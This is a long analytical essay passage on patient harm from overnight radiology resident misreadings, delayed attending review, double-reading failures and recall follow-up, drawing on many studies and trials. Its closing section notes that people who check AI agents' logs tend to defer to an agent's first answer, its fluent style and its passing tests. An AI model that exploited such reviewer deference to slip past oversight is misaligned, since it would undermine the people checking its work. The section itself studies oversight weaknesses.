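In the most serious group, 214 patients had a new treatment, a change of medication or an invasive test. Of these, 139 had already been admitted, 40 were still in the emergency department and 35 had gone home. A study restricted to discharged patients, like the one in Seoul, would have included about one in six of the 214.

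Inpatients have nurses and doctors nearby who may notice a problem before the final report arrives, and a correction can reach those staff quickly. But inpatients are also sicker, and an error can affect their treatment for the rest of the night. It is hard to guess which effect is larger. A change in treatment at 9 a.m. doesn't show whether the delay since 2 a.m. harmed the patient, so the 214 cases are better seen as opportunities for harm.

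*How are our residents doing on trauma tonight?* (2021) comes closer to measuring harm in a group of seriously injured patients. It covered 6,063 overnight reports on 1,214 trauma patients at Penn State. Software compared the preliminary and final texts, and radiologists graded the changes by severity. About two thirds of the reports were unchanged. The radiologists graded 100 as major changes of little clinical significance and found none that were highly significant or had harmed a patient. They attributed this partly to the severity of the patients' other injuries, since a newly found fracture might matter little in comparison. The result may not apply to a patient who comes in with stomach pain and leaves an hour later.

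*Preliminary radiology resident interpretations versus final attending radiologist interpretations* (Ruchman, Jaeger and colleagues, 2007) found more harm. The researchers reviewed the charts of patients with major discrepancies among 11,908 after-hours examinations at a community hospital in New Jersey. The error had no significant effect in 92.8% of cases, some negative effect in 6.9% and a significant negative effect in 0.3%. Yee's news report on the study, *Residents' reads reliable, study says*, gives the number of major discrepancies as 312, so these percentages amount to about 21 or 22 patients with some negative effect and one with a significant negative effect.

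Together these come to about 19 patients per 10,000 examinations, roughly eight times Seoul's rate. Ruchman and colleagues counted any negative effect on the patient's illness and did not restrict the study to people who had gone home, which probably explains most of the difference. They concluded that relying on residents' readings had "no detrimental effect" on the quality of care, but their figures support only the weaker claim that the effect was small.

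Later papers have misreported these numbers. Friedman and colleagues give a discrepancy rate of 24%, which includes minor discrepancies, and then apply the 7% to all of those misreadings, which would mean about 200 affected patients instead of 22. They also report no major negative effects, but the original study reports one.

The original figures were not very stable either. In the same group's earlier conference version, *Comparison of Preliminary Radiology Resident Interpretations versus Final Attending Interpretations* (2005), a team of internal medicine doctors reviewed the charts and found some negative effect in 8.8% of cases and an important one in 0.5%. The published percentages are about a quarter lower for what appears to be the same three-year set of examinations, so small changes in case selection or judgment could affect the figures as much as the errors themselves.

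### Harm from overcalls and mistaken corrections

Recall studies are better at finding misses than false positives. If a resident reports a disease that isn't there, the patient is more likely to stay in hospital for treatment than to go home and need to be called back. Only 13 of the 174 discrepancies at Penn State and 4 of the 28 in Toronto were false positives.

*Incidence and predictors of discrepancies in radiology resident interpretations of coronary CT* (Kim, Kim and Suh, 2025) examined heart scans from 766 emergency visits for chest pain at another Seoul hospital. The residents and the heart specialists disagreed in 82 cases about whether an artery had narrowed by half or more. The balance of errors was different here, with residents missing or underestimating the narrowing in 34 cases and overcalling it in 48.

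Fifteen of the 48 patients with overcalls had an invasive angiogram, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the arteries of the heart. Twelve of them, or 1.6% of all the visits, had no serious narrowing. That is far above any rate of harm in the recall studies, although an unnecessary angiogram is a very different harm from a delayed operation. The final report could not have prevented an angiogram done before it, but Kim and colleagues do not give the time of each procedure, so some may have been done after the correction, for other clinical reasons.

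Of the 34 patients with misses, nine had an angiogram because of the next day's final report and the doctors' clinical judgement. Seven of the nine had a serious narrowing, and doctors reopened an artery in five. One of those five had been admitted to the coronary care unit with unstable angina, a dangerous form of chest pain, 19 days after the scan. A further 16 patients had an unnecessary angiogram after both readers agreed that an artery had narrowed, so an audit of discrepancies would not have counted them.

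The second reader can also introduce an error. Chung, Strigel and colleagues (2008), in *Overnight Resident Interpretation of Torso CT and CTA*, had three more radiologists (two residents and an attending) review 114 major discrepancies. They sided with the original resident in 15. In a study of X-rays by Benger and Lyburn, summarised by the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2010), emergency doctors had been right in 39 of 175 disagreements with the final reading. Sixteen of those patients had extra tests or visits to resolve the disagreement. The harm is usually small, but a hospital that recalls patients more readily will cause more of it.

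### How well "harm is rare" holds up

Most of these papers conclude that harm is rare. Serious harm is almost certainly rare per scan, but the studies are much less informative about deaths and about patients who never came back.

As in the audits, under-recording is part of the problem. The Pennsylvania Authority collected 3,173 reports of disagreements between emergency doctors' and radiologists' readings from June 2004 to December 2008. One hospital filed 2,699 of them within two years. That hospital was probably running a quality project, and its doctors are unlikely to have made most of the state's errors. Hospitals filed 195 reports in 2008, none of them as a "Serious Event".

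But one of the Authority's published examples is a patient who fell during a seizure and was sent home after the first reader called the scan negative. A review the next day found that the spine was compressed, but nobody told the emergency doctors. The patient came back several days later and needed neurosurgery. A search limited to successful recalls would miss this patient because the hospital never called them back.

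Losing patients to follow-up can also hide harm. At Washington University, Mellnick and colleagues found that 502 patients had gone home by the time the attending identified the discrepancy. About 60% had non-urgent findings. The radiologists could reach about a quarter of that group only by registered letter, and 8% were lost to follow-up. Patients who can't be found may well differ from the rest, because some may have died or gone to another hospital.

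Thirty days is also short for some diseases. Tumours were the largest category in Seoul, with 180 of the 686 patients. A nine-hour delay will hardly ever matter to someone with a slow-growing tumour, but a message that never arrives can matter a great deal, and the damage may take years to appear. Son and colleagues did check outpatients' records beyond 30 days for adverse outcomes, but they counted only deaths that occurred in hospital within 30 days, so a recalled patient who died at home would not have been included.

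It also matters who decides whether an error caused harm. Emergency doctors judged their own cases in Toronto, and radiologists graded the consequences of radiology errors in the Penn State trauma study. Chung and colleagues found no death or illness "directly attributed" to a delayed diagnosis, but that link is hard to establish when the patient was already ill. The results could therefore understate harm even if everyone judged honestly.

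Even with perfect follow-up, the samples are too small to rule out occasional deaths. If a fraction p of recalled patients die because of the error, the chance of seeing no deaths among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. This is the highest true rate still reasonably compatible with a count of zero. For Seoul's 686 patients, it is about 0.44%.

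| Study | Patients or cases with no event | Event | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 686 | Death in hospital within 30 days | 0.44% |
| Penn State trauma study | 1,214 | Any harm, as graded by radiologists | 0.25% |
| Chung and colleagues | 99 | Death or illness attributed to delay | 3.0% |
| Friedman and colleagues | 28 | Death, in the doctor's opinion | 10% |
| Gergenti and Olympia | 16 | Death after returning | 17% |

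(The last two rates come from the exact formula, because the shortcut is less accurate for small groups.)

The Seoul hospital had about 95 recalls a year. At a death rate of 0.44%, one recalled patient would die roughly every two and a half years, and the hospital would still have a 5% chance of finding no deaths among the 686. That upper limit is about 2 deaths per 100,000 people scanned, which is very low but would still matter in a country that scans millions of people a year.

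Chance may explain why Chung and colleagues found no harm, as it may in the Nottingham audit. At Seoul's rate of 2.4 adverse outcomes per 10,000, their 4,786 CT scans would have produced about one case on average, with about a one-in-three chance of none.

The harm rate also depends on whether it is measured per scan or per important error. About 6% of the recalled patients in Seoul had an adverse outcome. In New Jersey, about 7% of the major discrepancies had a negative effect, and in Toronto the doctors blamed the misreading for extra illness in 3 of 28 cases, or 11%. The definitions differ and the Toronto sample is very small, but the results are close enough to suggest that roughly one important error in fifteen did noticeable harm despite the later review. The rate per scan is therefore low mostly because residents seldom make important errors. A first reader who made ten times as many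 would probably cause about ten times the harm, even if the same attendings checked the scans in the morning.

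## Trials and before-and-after studies of faster review

In Seoul, late final reports were associated with more admissions, but the hour of the scan may explain part of that. A study that deliberately changes the delay can separate its effect from that of the hour. A team in England did this by randomly assigning patients to fast or slow reports. Several Canadian hospitals sped up final reports for all patients, and researchers compared records from before and after the change.

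### A randomised trial in five English hospitals

Hardy, Snaith and Scally (2013), in *The impact of immediate reporting on interpretive discrepancies and patient referral pathways*, recruited 1,502 emergency department patients who needed an X-ray for a fresh injury. At these hospitals, an emergency doctor or nurse practitioner normally looks at the X-ray and treats the patient before the radiology department reports on it. The researchers randomly assigned 750 patients to this usual arrangement. These patients' X-ray reports took 1.09 days on average, and the slowest took more than nine days.

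Each of the other 752 patients waited in the X-ray department for about five minutes while a reporting radiographer (a radiographer qualified to write reports) wrote up their images. The emergency clinician then had both the report and the images before deciding what to do, so this was immediate review.

The emergency clinicians and the radiology department disagreed about 67 of 849 examinations (7.9%) when reports were delayed and 24 of 839 (2.9%) when they were immediate. Twelve of these 91 disagreements weren't really errors. Some were slips of terminology, such as the wrong number for a finger, and others were wrist injuries that doctors treat as fractures even when the X-ray looks normal. For the remaining 79, the researchers reviewed the images and the patients' notes three to six months later to work out who had been wrong.

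| | Immediate report | Delayed report |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 752 | 750 |
| Misses by emergency staff | 1 | 12 |
| Overcalls by emergency staff | 14 | 35 |
| Misses by radiology | 1 | 2 |
| Overcalls by radiology | 3 | 11 |
| Patients recalled | 0 | 7 |
| Discharged from the department | 415 | 395 |
| Referred to a hospital clinic | 286 | 288 |
| Admitted | 44 | 58 |
| Total days in hospital | 245 | 305 |
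| Mean time in the emergency department | 137 minutes | 136 minutes |

All seven recalled patients had injuries that the emergency staff had missed. Immediate reporting avoided about one recall for every 107 reports, although with no recalls among 752 patients, the true recall rate could still be as high as 0.4%. The radiology department has to write the reports anyway, so the extra effort is having someone there to write them while the patient waits.

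The fall in disagreements probably overstates the gain in accuracy a little. Hardy and colleagues assumed that both readers were correct whenever they agreed, but a clinician who copied the report would agree with it even if it was wrong. They also looked for patients who came back to the same group of hospitals with the same injury within two weeks, and found seven in each half of the trial. The diagnosis didn't change for any of them, so it was probably rare for both readers to miss the same injury.

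Emergency staff still overcalled 14 injuries when a correct report was available. Immediate review helps only if the person acting on the X-ray reads the report and believes it. The radiology department's own errors also fell, from 13 to 4. Hardy and colleagues suggest that having the patient nearby and being able to influence how the X-ray is taken both help.

### What the faster reports didn't change

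Discharges, clinic referrals, admissions, total bed days and time in the department did not differ significantly. For referrals, at least, the trial was too small to detect the expected effect. Emergency staff made 21 fewer overcalls with immediate reports. Even if avoiding each overcall had saved a clinic visit, the difference would have been 21 patients, and statistical significance required about 37.

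The researchers did find significantly fewer short admissions with immediate reports. Stays of five days or less totaled 40 bed days with immediate reports and 92 with delayed ones. This difference is hard to attribute to preventing errors, because only 2 of the 58 patients admitted in the delayed group had a disputed X-ray. Prompt reports may have helped doctors settle other decisions sooner, but the difference could also be a chance result of splitting the data at five days. Hardy and colleagues want a larger study to confirm it.

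Hardy, Hutton and Snaith (2013) analysed the costs of the same trial in *Is a radiographer led immediate reporting service for emergency department referrals*. Immediate reporting saved an average of £23.40 a patient, or about £17,600 across the half of the trial that received it. The 60 fewer bed days would account for the whole saving if each cost about £290. If they were its main source, the saving depends mostly on a difference that could easily be due to chance.

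Patients also rated their own health at the start and eight weeks later on a standard questionnaire, the EQ-5D. The improvement did not differ significantly between the two halves. A large difference was unlikely, because only 12 of the 750 patients with delayed reports had a missed injury. If each of them had lost a tenth of full health, the group's average would have moved by less than 0.002 on a scale where full health is 1.

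The trial can't show how much harm a delayed review would cause in urgent CT. About 92% of the examinations were of limbs, shoulders or hips, and most of the rest were of the spine. The researchers left out chest and abdominal X-rays because most of the radiographers weren't qualified to report them. Patients had to be well enough to give consent, and the service closed at 2 a.m. A missed wrist fracture is painful and may heal badly, but it rarely becomes an emergency by the next afternoon. A perforated bowel or a growing bleed leaves much less time to correct a mistake, so a day's delay could do far more harm than it did in the trial.

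### Overnight attendings at Sunnybrook

Sunnybrook, a large trauma centre in Toronto, put an attending radiologist on the night shift in September 2017. Diagnostic Imaging's *Add an Attending to the ED Overnight, Decimate Imaging Recalls* (2021) describes the change and the study of it led by Rawan Abu Mughli. Residents still wrote preliminary reports within two hours, but the attending now issued the final report on urgent scans the same night. The researchers searched the records for emergency patients who had a scan overnight, went home and came back within 48 hours because of the scan.

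| Period | Overnight examinations | Recalls | Recalls per 10,000 examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2016" | 13,883 | 54 | 39 |
| "2017" | 14,463 | 61 | 42 |
| "2018" | 15,112 | 7 | 5 |

Diagnostic Imaging presents the study periods as calendar years, but the researchers counted both 2016 and 2017 as before the change, which doesn't fit a start in September 2017. The middle group was presumably a twelve-month period that ended before the attendings started. A count of 61 would also be surprisingly high if the new cover had been in place for a third of the year.

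The 89% drop is too large and sudden to be due to chance or to gradual improvement in residents' training. But fewer recalls don't necessarily mean less harm, because a hospital that finishes its final reports before patients leave will have very few recalls almost by definition. Some of the corrections that used to come by phone in the morning now come at the bedside at 3 a.m. How much that helps depends on what would have happened to the patient while waiting for the correction, which Sunnybrook's count doesn't measure.

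Recalls can also fall because errors go unnoticed. If the night attending overlooks something and nobody reads the scan again, no one will call the patient back. A patient who returned after three days, or went to another hospital, wouldn't appear in the count either.

The Seoul figures allow a rough guess at the benefit. At its old rate, Sunnybrook would have had about 61 recalls in the final year, so the attendings prevented about 54. Around 6% of recalled patients in Seoul had an adverse outcome, nearly always a delayed operation. If the rate was the same at Sunnybrook, about three of those 54 patients would have had an adverse outcome, and the faster report might have spared some of them. This estimate excludes patients still in the hospital, who may have benefited more. At Washington University, only about one in six of the patients whose treatment changed most had gone home.

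The gain should be larger where recalls are more common or patients are harder to reach. UCSF Radiology's *New Clinical Program* reports that under next-day review, San Francisco's public trauma hospital had to call back about 2.7% of patients sent home from the emergency department, which posed particular challenges for the people it serves. Sunnybrook's old rate was about 0.6% of patients. In May 2024, Toronto's children's hospital also began providing final reports overnight, with an emergency radiologist on site from 8 p.m. to 8 a.m., according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *SickKids improves night coverage for DI* (2025).

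### Shorter stays in Vancouver but not at Mount Sinai

Vancouver General Hospital began round-the-clock cover by staff radiologists on 1 October 2013, according to Health Research BC's *Clinical impact of 24/7 on-site staff radiologist coverage*. Sabeena Jalal and colleagues compared a period before the change (March to September 2013) with one after it (September 2014 to March 2015). AuntMinnie reported their conference results, which covered about 6,000 head CT scans of injured patients.

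The average wait for a first interpretation fell from 9 hours 38 minutes to 54 minutes. The wait for the final report fell from more than 26 hours to about two. (AuntMinnie calls these figures means, while RSNA's *Researchers Analyze Impact of 24/7 Emergency Room Radiology Staffing for Brain CT*, from the Radiological Society of North America, gives the same numbers as medians.)

The most urgent patients' average time in the emergency department fell by 25 minutes, from 3 hours 52 minutes to 3 hours 27 minutes. The share of patients admitted to the hospital fell from 20.71% to 19.16%, a drop of about one admission in thirteen. Both changes were statistically significant, in a study period with more than 50,000 emergency patients. But the first period was spring and summer, and the second was autumn and winter more than a year later. The patients may have differed, and the hospital may have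 made other changes between the two periods.

Jalal and colleagues also found that discrepancies on head CT fell from about 11% to less than 1%. I wouldn't rely on that figure alone, and neither should hospitals planning to copy the scheme, because when a staff radiologist reads the scan from the start, there may be no preliminary report for the final one to contradict.

In 2011, Mount Sinai Hospital in Toronto asked its on-call specialist radiologist to read all the evening's CT scans before 10 p.m. and the later ones before 8 a.m., which was cheaper than keeping an attending in the building. *Clinical impact of extending after-hours radiology coverage for emergency department computed tomography* (Dabbo, Varner and colleagues, 2014) compared 871 scans from the 12 weeks before the change with 944 from the 12 weeks after. The time from scan to final report fell from 29.7 hours to 9.4.

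Patients did not move through the department any faster. Length of stay was 7.1 hours before the change and 7.8 hours after, and admissions went from 25.7% to 28.0%, but neither difference was significant. Dabbo and colleagues think emergency doctors act on whichever report comes first, preliminary or final. That may explain why the results differed from those in Vancouver, where the first reading also became much faster. At Mount Sinai, most patients already had a resident's reading, so a faster final report could only make corrections arrive sooner.

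Final reports arrived about 20 hours sooner, but the median time for emergency doctors to resolve a discrepancy fell only from 20.7 hours to 13.3. Dabbo and colleagues take this to mean that patients heard about seven hours sooner. A corrected report can still sit in a queue until a doctor opens it, so a hospital that wants a shorter review delay has to get corrections to doctors faster as well as speed up the reading.

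### Whether a faster check is a worse one

Bruno and colleagues object that a hospital with a night attending usually loses its second reading and its specialist review, and this applies to all of these schemes to some degree. Michael Bruno made the case more strongly in a panel debate reported in Health Imaging's *RSNA 2017* (2017), where he said that residents are at least as accurate as attendings on emergency scans, and probably more so. He also objected that patients scanned at night would get a generalist's reading while daytime patients got a specialist's. The other three panellists disagreed.

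The claim about residents goes further than the evidence. Wu and colleagues' pooled rates were slightly better for residents, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Bruno's argument doesn't depend on residents being better, though. If an attending and a resident are about equally accurate, replacing one with the other doesn't improve the first reading, and it removes the second reading.

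Even a fairly large gap in skill may not justify replacing a trainee's reading and the morning check with a single reading by a consultant. In the British study of emergency abdominal CT, consultants had about a third fewer major discrepancies than trainees. If a consultant replaced the trainee and nobody read the scans again, about two thirds of the errors would remain uncorrected. A trainee's reading followed by a morning check would do equally well if the check corrected about a third of the trainee's errors in time.

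The argument is weaker against a hybrid like Sunnybrook's, where the resident reads each scan and an attending checks it the same night. Two people still look at the scan, and the correction comes sooner, but the patient may lose the specialist's review. Suppose the morning specialist would catch 100 important errors and the night attending would catch 90 of them, leaving ten uncorrected. If roughly one important error in fifteen does noticeable harm despite a morning correction, as the follow-up studies suggest, the specialist's correction would come too late for about seven patients. Not all of the ten uncorrected errors would do harm, so the two systems would cause similar amounts of harm. The choice would then depend on how many errors the night attending misses, which can't be determined from Sunnybrook's recall count.

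Night readers may miss slightly more. Zhou and colleagues found slightly more major discrepancies overnight than by day on advanced scans, even among fully trained radiologists. Pearson, in *Radiologist accuracy takes a hit overnight, especially with advanced imaging exams*, quotes their suggestion that hospitals keep advanced scans for daytime reading when possible. A patient who needs a scan at 2 a.m. can't wait until daytime, but a hospital could have an attending read it at once and a specialist look again in the morning.

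Scheinfeld and Dym (2021), in *Update on establishing and managing an overnight emergency radiology division*, defend having attending radiologists work overnight. They doubt that trainees working alone could give better care than attendings, and they note that a final report during the night lets doctors send home patients they would otherwise keep until morning. But they concede that an emergency radiologist may read an unfamiliar device or a rare disease less well than a specialist, and that some subtle findings may never be noticed. They also acknowledge that many of the arguments on both sides lack data on patient outcomes.

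Diagnostic Imaging reported a more favourable result from 29,636 examinations that 17 residents read with an attending in the building. The discrepancy rate on CT was 0.5%, compared with 2.4% in earlier literature on residents. The audits showed that differences in counting can easily produce a gap of that size. Residents who can ask the attending about a doubtful scan before writing anything will also have fewer discrepancies, and if that explains the lower rate, the benefit is real.

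Mount Sinai's scheme comes closest to keeping everything Bruno wants. Residents still wrote preliminary reports on about 70% of the scans, down from 90%, and a specialist still wrote the final reports. But a scan at 11 p.m. could wait until 8 a.m., so review was not immediate.

### The cost in money and training

Dabbo and colleagues describe the extra cost of Mount Sinai's scheme as minimal. Keeping an attending in the building all night costs much more. Coleman, Holalkere and colleagues (2016), in *Radiology 24/7 In-House Attending Coverage*, put their institution's investment at $850,000. CT reports became 69% faster, but MRI reports only 7% faster. If $850,000 were the yearly cost of preventing the roughly three adverse outcomes estimated for Sunnybrook, preventing each one would cost more than $250,000, before counting any benefit to inpatients. Jalal and colleagues, by contrast, estimated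 that Vancouver's service paid for itself.

Overnight coverage is expensive partly because the hours are unpopular. Scheinfeld and Dym cite an 18% pay premium for overnight radiologists. They recommend one week of nights followed by two weeks off, so a hospital needs three radiologists to fill each night post.

The effect on training is harder to quantify. *24/7/365 in-house radiologist coverage* (2014) surveyed 146 residents at six academic departments, three with attendings all night and three without. According to AuntMinnie's *Residents value overnight attendings, but crave independence*, residents with an attending present dictated fewer than half of the overnight reports, compared with more than 80% where residents worked alone. Most of the residents' comments about round-the-clock coverage were negative and concerned the loss of autonomy.

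Other residents were happier in a survey that Scheinfeld and Dym cite. After attendings joined the night shift, 95% felt they still had enough independence, and 84% said that being on call had become more educational. *The impact of on-site attending radiologist overnight coverage on radiology resident learning* (2014) found that residents received more feedback and that their national exam scores did not drop. These results don't show how well the residents read scans ten years later, when they sign the final reports themselves.

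### Closer supervision outside radiology

Two randomised trials in other parts of the hospital tested whether patients do better when a senior doctor supervises trainees more closely. In a trial published in 2018, 22 attending physicians on a general medical service either joined the residents' rounds on patients already admitted or stayed away but remained available. The medical error rate was 15% lower with the attending present (91.1 versus 107.6 per 1,000 patient-days), but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.21). The most junior doctors spoke less when the attending was there.

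Kerlin, Small and colleagues (2013), in *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit*, studied 1,598 very ill patients at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital. In randomly chosen weeks, an intensive care specialist worked from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. In the other weeks, residents ran the unit at night and could phone the daytime specialists. About 19% of patients died in the unit with the specialist present and 18% without, and length of stay was nearly the same. The result held for the sickest patients and for the months when the residents were least experienced. Pooling the trial with three non-randomised studies also gave no sign of an effect on deaths.

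Like Hardy's results, these show no measurable improvement in patients' health from closer supervision. They are weaker support for leaving trainees unchecked until morning. The confidence interval in the intensive care trial includes a reduction of nearly two deaths per 100 patients, which would be a very large benefit. The residents in that trial were also expected to discuss every new admission and every critical event within an hour with a specialist or a doctor in the last stage of specialist training. Kerlin and colleagues were therefore comparing a senior doctor at the bedside with one available by phone. A wait of at most an hour is also much shorter than the roughly nine hours that a misread scan can wait in Seoul.

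## Errors that a later review misses or finds too late

A faster morning review doesn't help if the reviewer also misses the error. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Unlocking Solutions in Imaging* (2021) describes a case from England. In August 2017, a patient had a CT scan, mainly to see how far her breast cancer had spread. The scan also showed a lesion on the pancreas, which the radiologist did not report. Radiologists missed the pancreatic tumour again on repeat scans in December 2018. Staff saw it only when the patient returned to hospital in January 2019 and they looked at the 2017 scan again. By then doctors could offer only palliative care. No report had mentioned the tumour before January 2019, so an audit comparing the reports would have found nothing wrong.

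Other errors get through because the review comes months late or because nobody acts on the correction. Sometimes the patient has already had a treatment that doctors can't undo.

### When both readers miss the same thing

Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review*, collected 46 studies in which a second specialist reread scans, excluding studies that dealt only with trainees. The rate of significant discrepancies ranged from 0.4% in a study of emergency head CT to 22% in a study of children's scans reread at a specialist hospital. Like the rates from the overnight audits, these rates measure disagreements, so they don't include errors that both readers missed.

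Some of the studies measured readers against a separate standard, such as a later colonoscopy or an expert panel. The table gives the share of real findings that one reader and two readers detected. The last column gives the calculated share that two readers would detect if their misses were unrelated.

| What the readers looked for | One reader | Two readers | Two readers, if misses were unrelated |
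|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer on chest X-rays | 33% | 46% | 55% |
| Lung nodules on CT | 50% | 63% | 75% |
| Lung nodules on low-dose CT | 64% | 79% | 87% |
| Bowel abnormalities on barium X-rays | 68% | 82% | 90% |

In the low-dose CT study, one reader missed 36% of the nodules. If a second reader's misses were unrelated, the two would both miss 13% of the nodules (36% of 36%), but they both missed 21%. In every row, two readers did worse than this calculation predicts, so they tended to miss the same things, probably because some findings are faint or in an awkward place.

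Test sets like these usually contain more difficult cases than an ordinary night does, so the percentages don't apply to a hospital. But hospital readers probably also tend to miss the same findings as each other. That tendency may even be stronger there, because a morning attending usually starts from the resident's report, whereas the readers in the chest X-ray study worked independently. When pairs in that study read the films together and agreed on an answer, they found 37% of the cancers, hardly more than one person reading alone.

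A first report can mislead later reviewers. In one Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman case, the report on a CT scan mentioned a lesion in the patient's right pelvis but left out a possible bladder cancer. A team of radiology, cancer and urology specialists then discussed the case and also missed the bladder problem, because the radiologist's opinion had directed the urologist to a different area. The patient may have missed five months of tests because of the omission.

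A reviewer can also replace a correct reading with a wrong one. In a case from the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Patients being harmed due to repeated mistakes in reading scans* (2025), hospitals in Tenerife and Gillingham both identified a man's brain tumour as a very aggressive cancer. Specialists at King's College Hospital in London reviewed the scans and decided the tumour was benign. He had surgery about nine months late and died four weeks afterwards. An audit that treats the most senior reading as the truth would have counted the two correct readings as errors.

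Specialist second readings are still usually better than the first. In two studies that Geijer and Geijer include, the second reading was more accurate in 84% and 90% of the cases where researchers could establish the right answer. In the other 16% and 10%, it was no improvement.

### Reviews that came months late or never

The Care Quality Commission's *Radiology review* (2018) followed inspections that had found serious reporting problems at three English hospital trusts. Some images at these trusts had reports only from clinicians who lacked adequate training in reading them. The hospitals therefore treated patients on the basis of a first reading, as many teaching hospitals do at night, but without the second reading that is supposed to follow.

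The Care Quality Commission, which regulates English hospitals, then examined 30 trusts in detail. For emergency scans, one trust aimed to report within an hour and another within two working days. Targets for outpatient scans ranged from 5 to 21 days. Four other trusts told the commission that they had significant backlogs at the end of 2017, and all four had cleared or greatly reduced them by July 2018. According to Cancer Research UK's *NHS scan delays must be addressed, says health regulator* (2018), scans at one trust had waited eight months.

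A backlog of unreported X-rays can grow for years before anyone outside the department notices. Inspectors visited Worcestershire's hospitals in July 2016 after a member of the public raised concerns. The trust later confirmed that it had 25,622 unreported images dating back to 2013, according to National Health Executive's *CQC orders trust to clear radiology backlog over patient harm fears* (2016).

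More than 30,000 chest, abdominal and spinal X-rays in Portsmouth went without review by a radiologist or a suitably trained clinician. HSJ's *Patients suffered severe harm caused by delays reviewing chest x-rays* reports that three patients suffered severe harm, in addition to two earlier deaths and one other patient harmed. That is six patients, or about 2 per 10,000 X-rays. An independent report supported the trust's decision to give certain X-rays a low priority, and the low rate of harm helps explain why such a decision can look reasonable. The outcome was still disastrous for the six patients, and the count includes only the harm that the trust could trace.

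At University Hospital Kerry in Ireland, the errors were in the work of one temporary consultant. After three serious cases came to light, the hospital arranged for radiologists to reread 46,234 scans from 26,754 patients. RTÉ News' *Kerry scans review finds 11 cancer diagnoses were delayed* gives the results:

| Result of the rereading | Scans | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, or a minor abnormality of no continuing importance | 44,831 | 97.0% |
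| Unreported finding, unlikely to matter but perhaps needing a new scan | 1,298 | 2.8% |
| Unreported finding of potentially significant concern | 105 | 0.2% |

The hospital recalled 422 patients for new scans, and 59 of them needed further care. Eleven patients had their cancer diagnosis delayed by between two days and 76 weeks, and four of the 11 had died by the time the report came out. The Irish Times' *Scan reading errors at Kerry hospital linked to four premature deaths* reports that the patient who waited 76 weeks had lung cancer and was one of the four. An earlier diagnosis might not have saved all four, and RTÉ News notes that in a small number of the 11 cases the delay had not affected the options for a cure.

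The rereading uncovered only three of the 11 cancers, or one for every 15,400 scans. The others were discovered when patients returned to the hospital ill or through separate reviews. The rereading was also slow. The health service told the Irish government about the problem in September 2017, and the report appeared in December 2018, according to a minister's answer published by the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2021).

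An earlier Irish inquiry also began with patients whose cancer had already become obvious. HSE's *Review of Chest X-Rays and CT Scans at Louth Meath Hospitals* describes how Ireland's health service reviewed another temporary radiologist's work in 2008, after missed diagnoses in a small number of patients who later died of lung cancer.

### Corrections that nobody acts on

The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch's *Failures in communication or follow-up of unexpected significant radiological findings* concerns a 76-year-old woman whose chest X-ray showed a possible lung cancer. The radiology department noticed it only after she had left the cardiac ward. The Society of Radiographers' *Communication failures put patients at risk* (2019) reports that letters about the finding to the cardiac team and her family doctor never arrived, and that nobody acted on an email that did. She went more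 than three months without treatment and died a few months later.

A discrepancy audit would probably have counted this case as a success for the second reader. A department that closes cases after sending a message would also have closed this one. To know if the correction worked, the department has to check whether someone saw the patient.

The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman analysed 25 complaints in 2021. In half of them, hospitals either had not followed their policies on acting on important unexpected findings or had policies too unclear to follow. Nearly a third involved a delay in reviewing or reporting an image. All 25 cases went badly enough for someone to pursue a complaint to the end, so they show how follow-up can fail but not how often it does.

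Hospitals' own incident records may not show how often reviews miss errors or find them too late. According to BBC News' *Repeated failures in reading scans costing lives, ombudsman says*, the ombudsman upheld or partly upheld 45 cases involving medical imaging over four years, and in every one the organisations involved had failed to notice that anything had gone wrong. In one case, an 82-year-old man's X-ray suggested a blocked bowel, but nobody reviewed it and the hospital sent him home.

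### Overcalls that have already led to treatment

Treatment starts late when the final report corrects a miss, but the correction of an overcall may come after the treatment is over. Twelve of the Seoul heart patients had an invasive angiogram that found no serious narrowing, and a later report could not have undone the procedure. Other treatments can be only partly undone. For example, a doctor can stop blood thinners in the morning if there was never a clot, but can't undo a bleed they caused overnight.

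Overcalls are also harder to discover afterwards than missed disease. A missed cancer keeps growing and the patient eventually comes back, but a patient treated for a disease they never had may recover well, and doctors will then record the treatment as a success. The angiograms were unusual because the procedure itself showed whether the artery had narrowed. The small number of overcalls in the recall studies is therefore weak evidence that overcalls rarely do harm.

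A second reader catches missed findings but also adds false positives. In one study that Geijer and Geijer include, a second reading of 186 bowel CT scans raised the number of cancers found from 11 to 12 and the number of false positives from 5 to 10. The extra detection may be worth the added false positives if they lead only to another test, but may not be if they lead straight to surgery.

### Why slow diseases escape short studies

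A missed tumour is counted as an error only after it causes symptoms, the patient returns, a doctor makes the diagnosis, and someone thinks to reopen the old scan. This can take many months. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch's *Missed detection of lung cancer on chest X-rays* (2021) describes a patient who saw a family doctor repeatedly and had three chest X-rays before anyone identified the possible cancer, a delay of eight months.

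Most studies of overnight errors end long before 76 weeks, the longest delay in Kerry. If missed cancers came to light at an even rate over that period, about one in eighteen would come to light during a study with 30 days of follow-up.

Longer follow-up doesn't help if it covers the wrong patients. Dean and colleagues followed patients in Nottingham for two years, long enough for many missed tumours to appear, but they left out patients whose two reports agreed. The findings that harm is rare are therefore most reliable for diseases that get worse within days, such as appendicitis, and least reliable for cancer.

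### People who check AI work afterwards

A person who reviews an AI agent's log can also miss what the agent missed, open the log too late or send a correction that nobody reads. The first answer may influence the reviewer more than it does in radiology. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people accept automated suggestions even when these are wrong, and that they are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Other studies it cites found that users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate.

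*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper whose authors chose evidence to support an argument, so it is a poor guide to the size of the effect. For CT, Wu and colleagues found a sixfold gap between second readers who could see the first report and those who couldn't, but this gives at most a rough idea of the size.

Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers who supervised coding agents also took shortcuts. The developers assumed that an agent's plan accurately described what it would do and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

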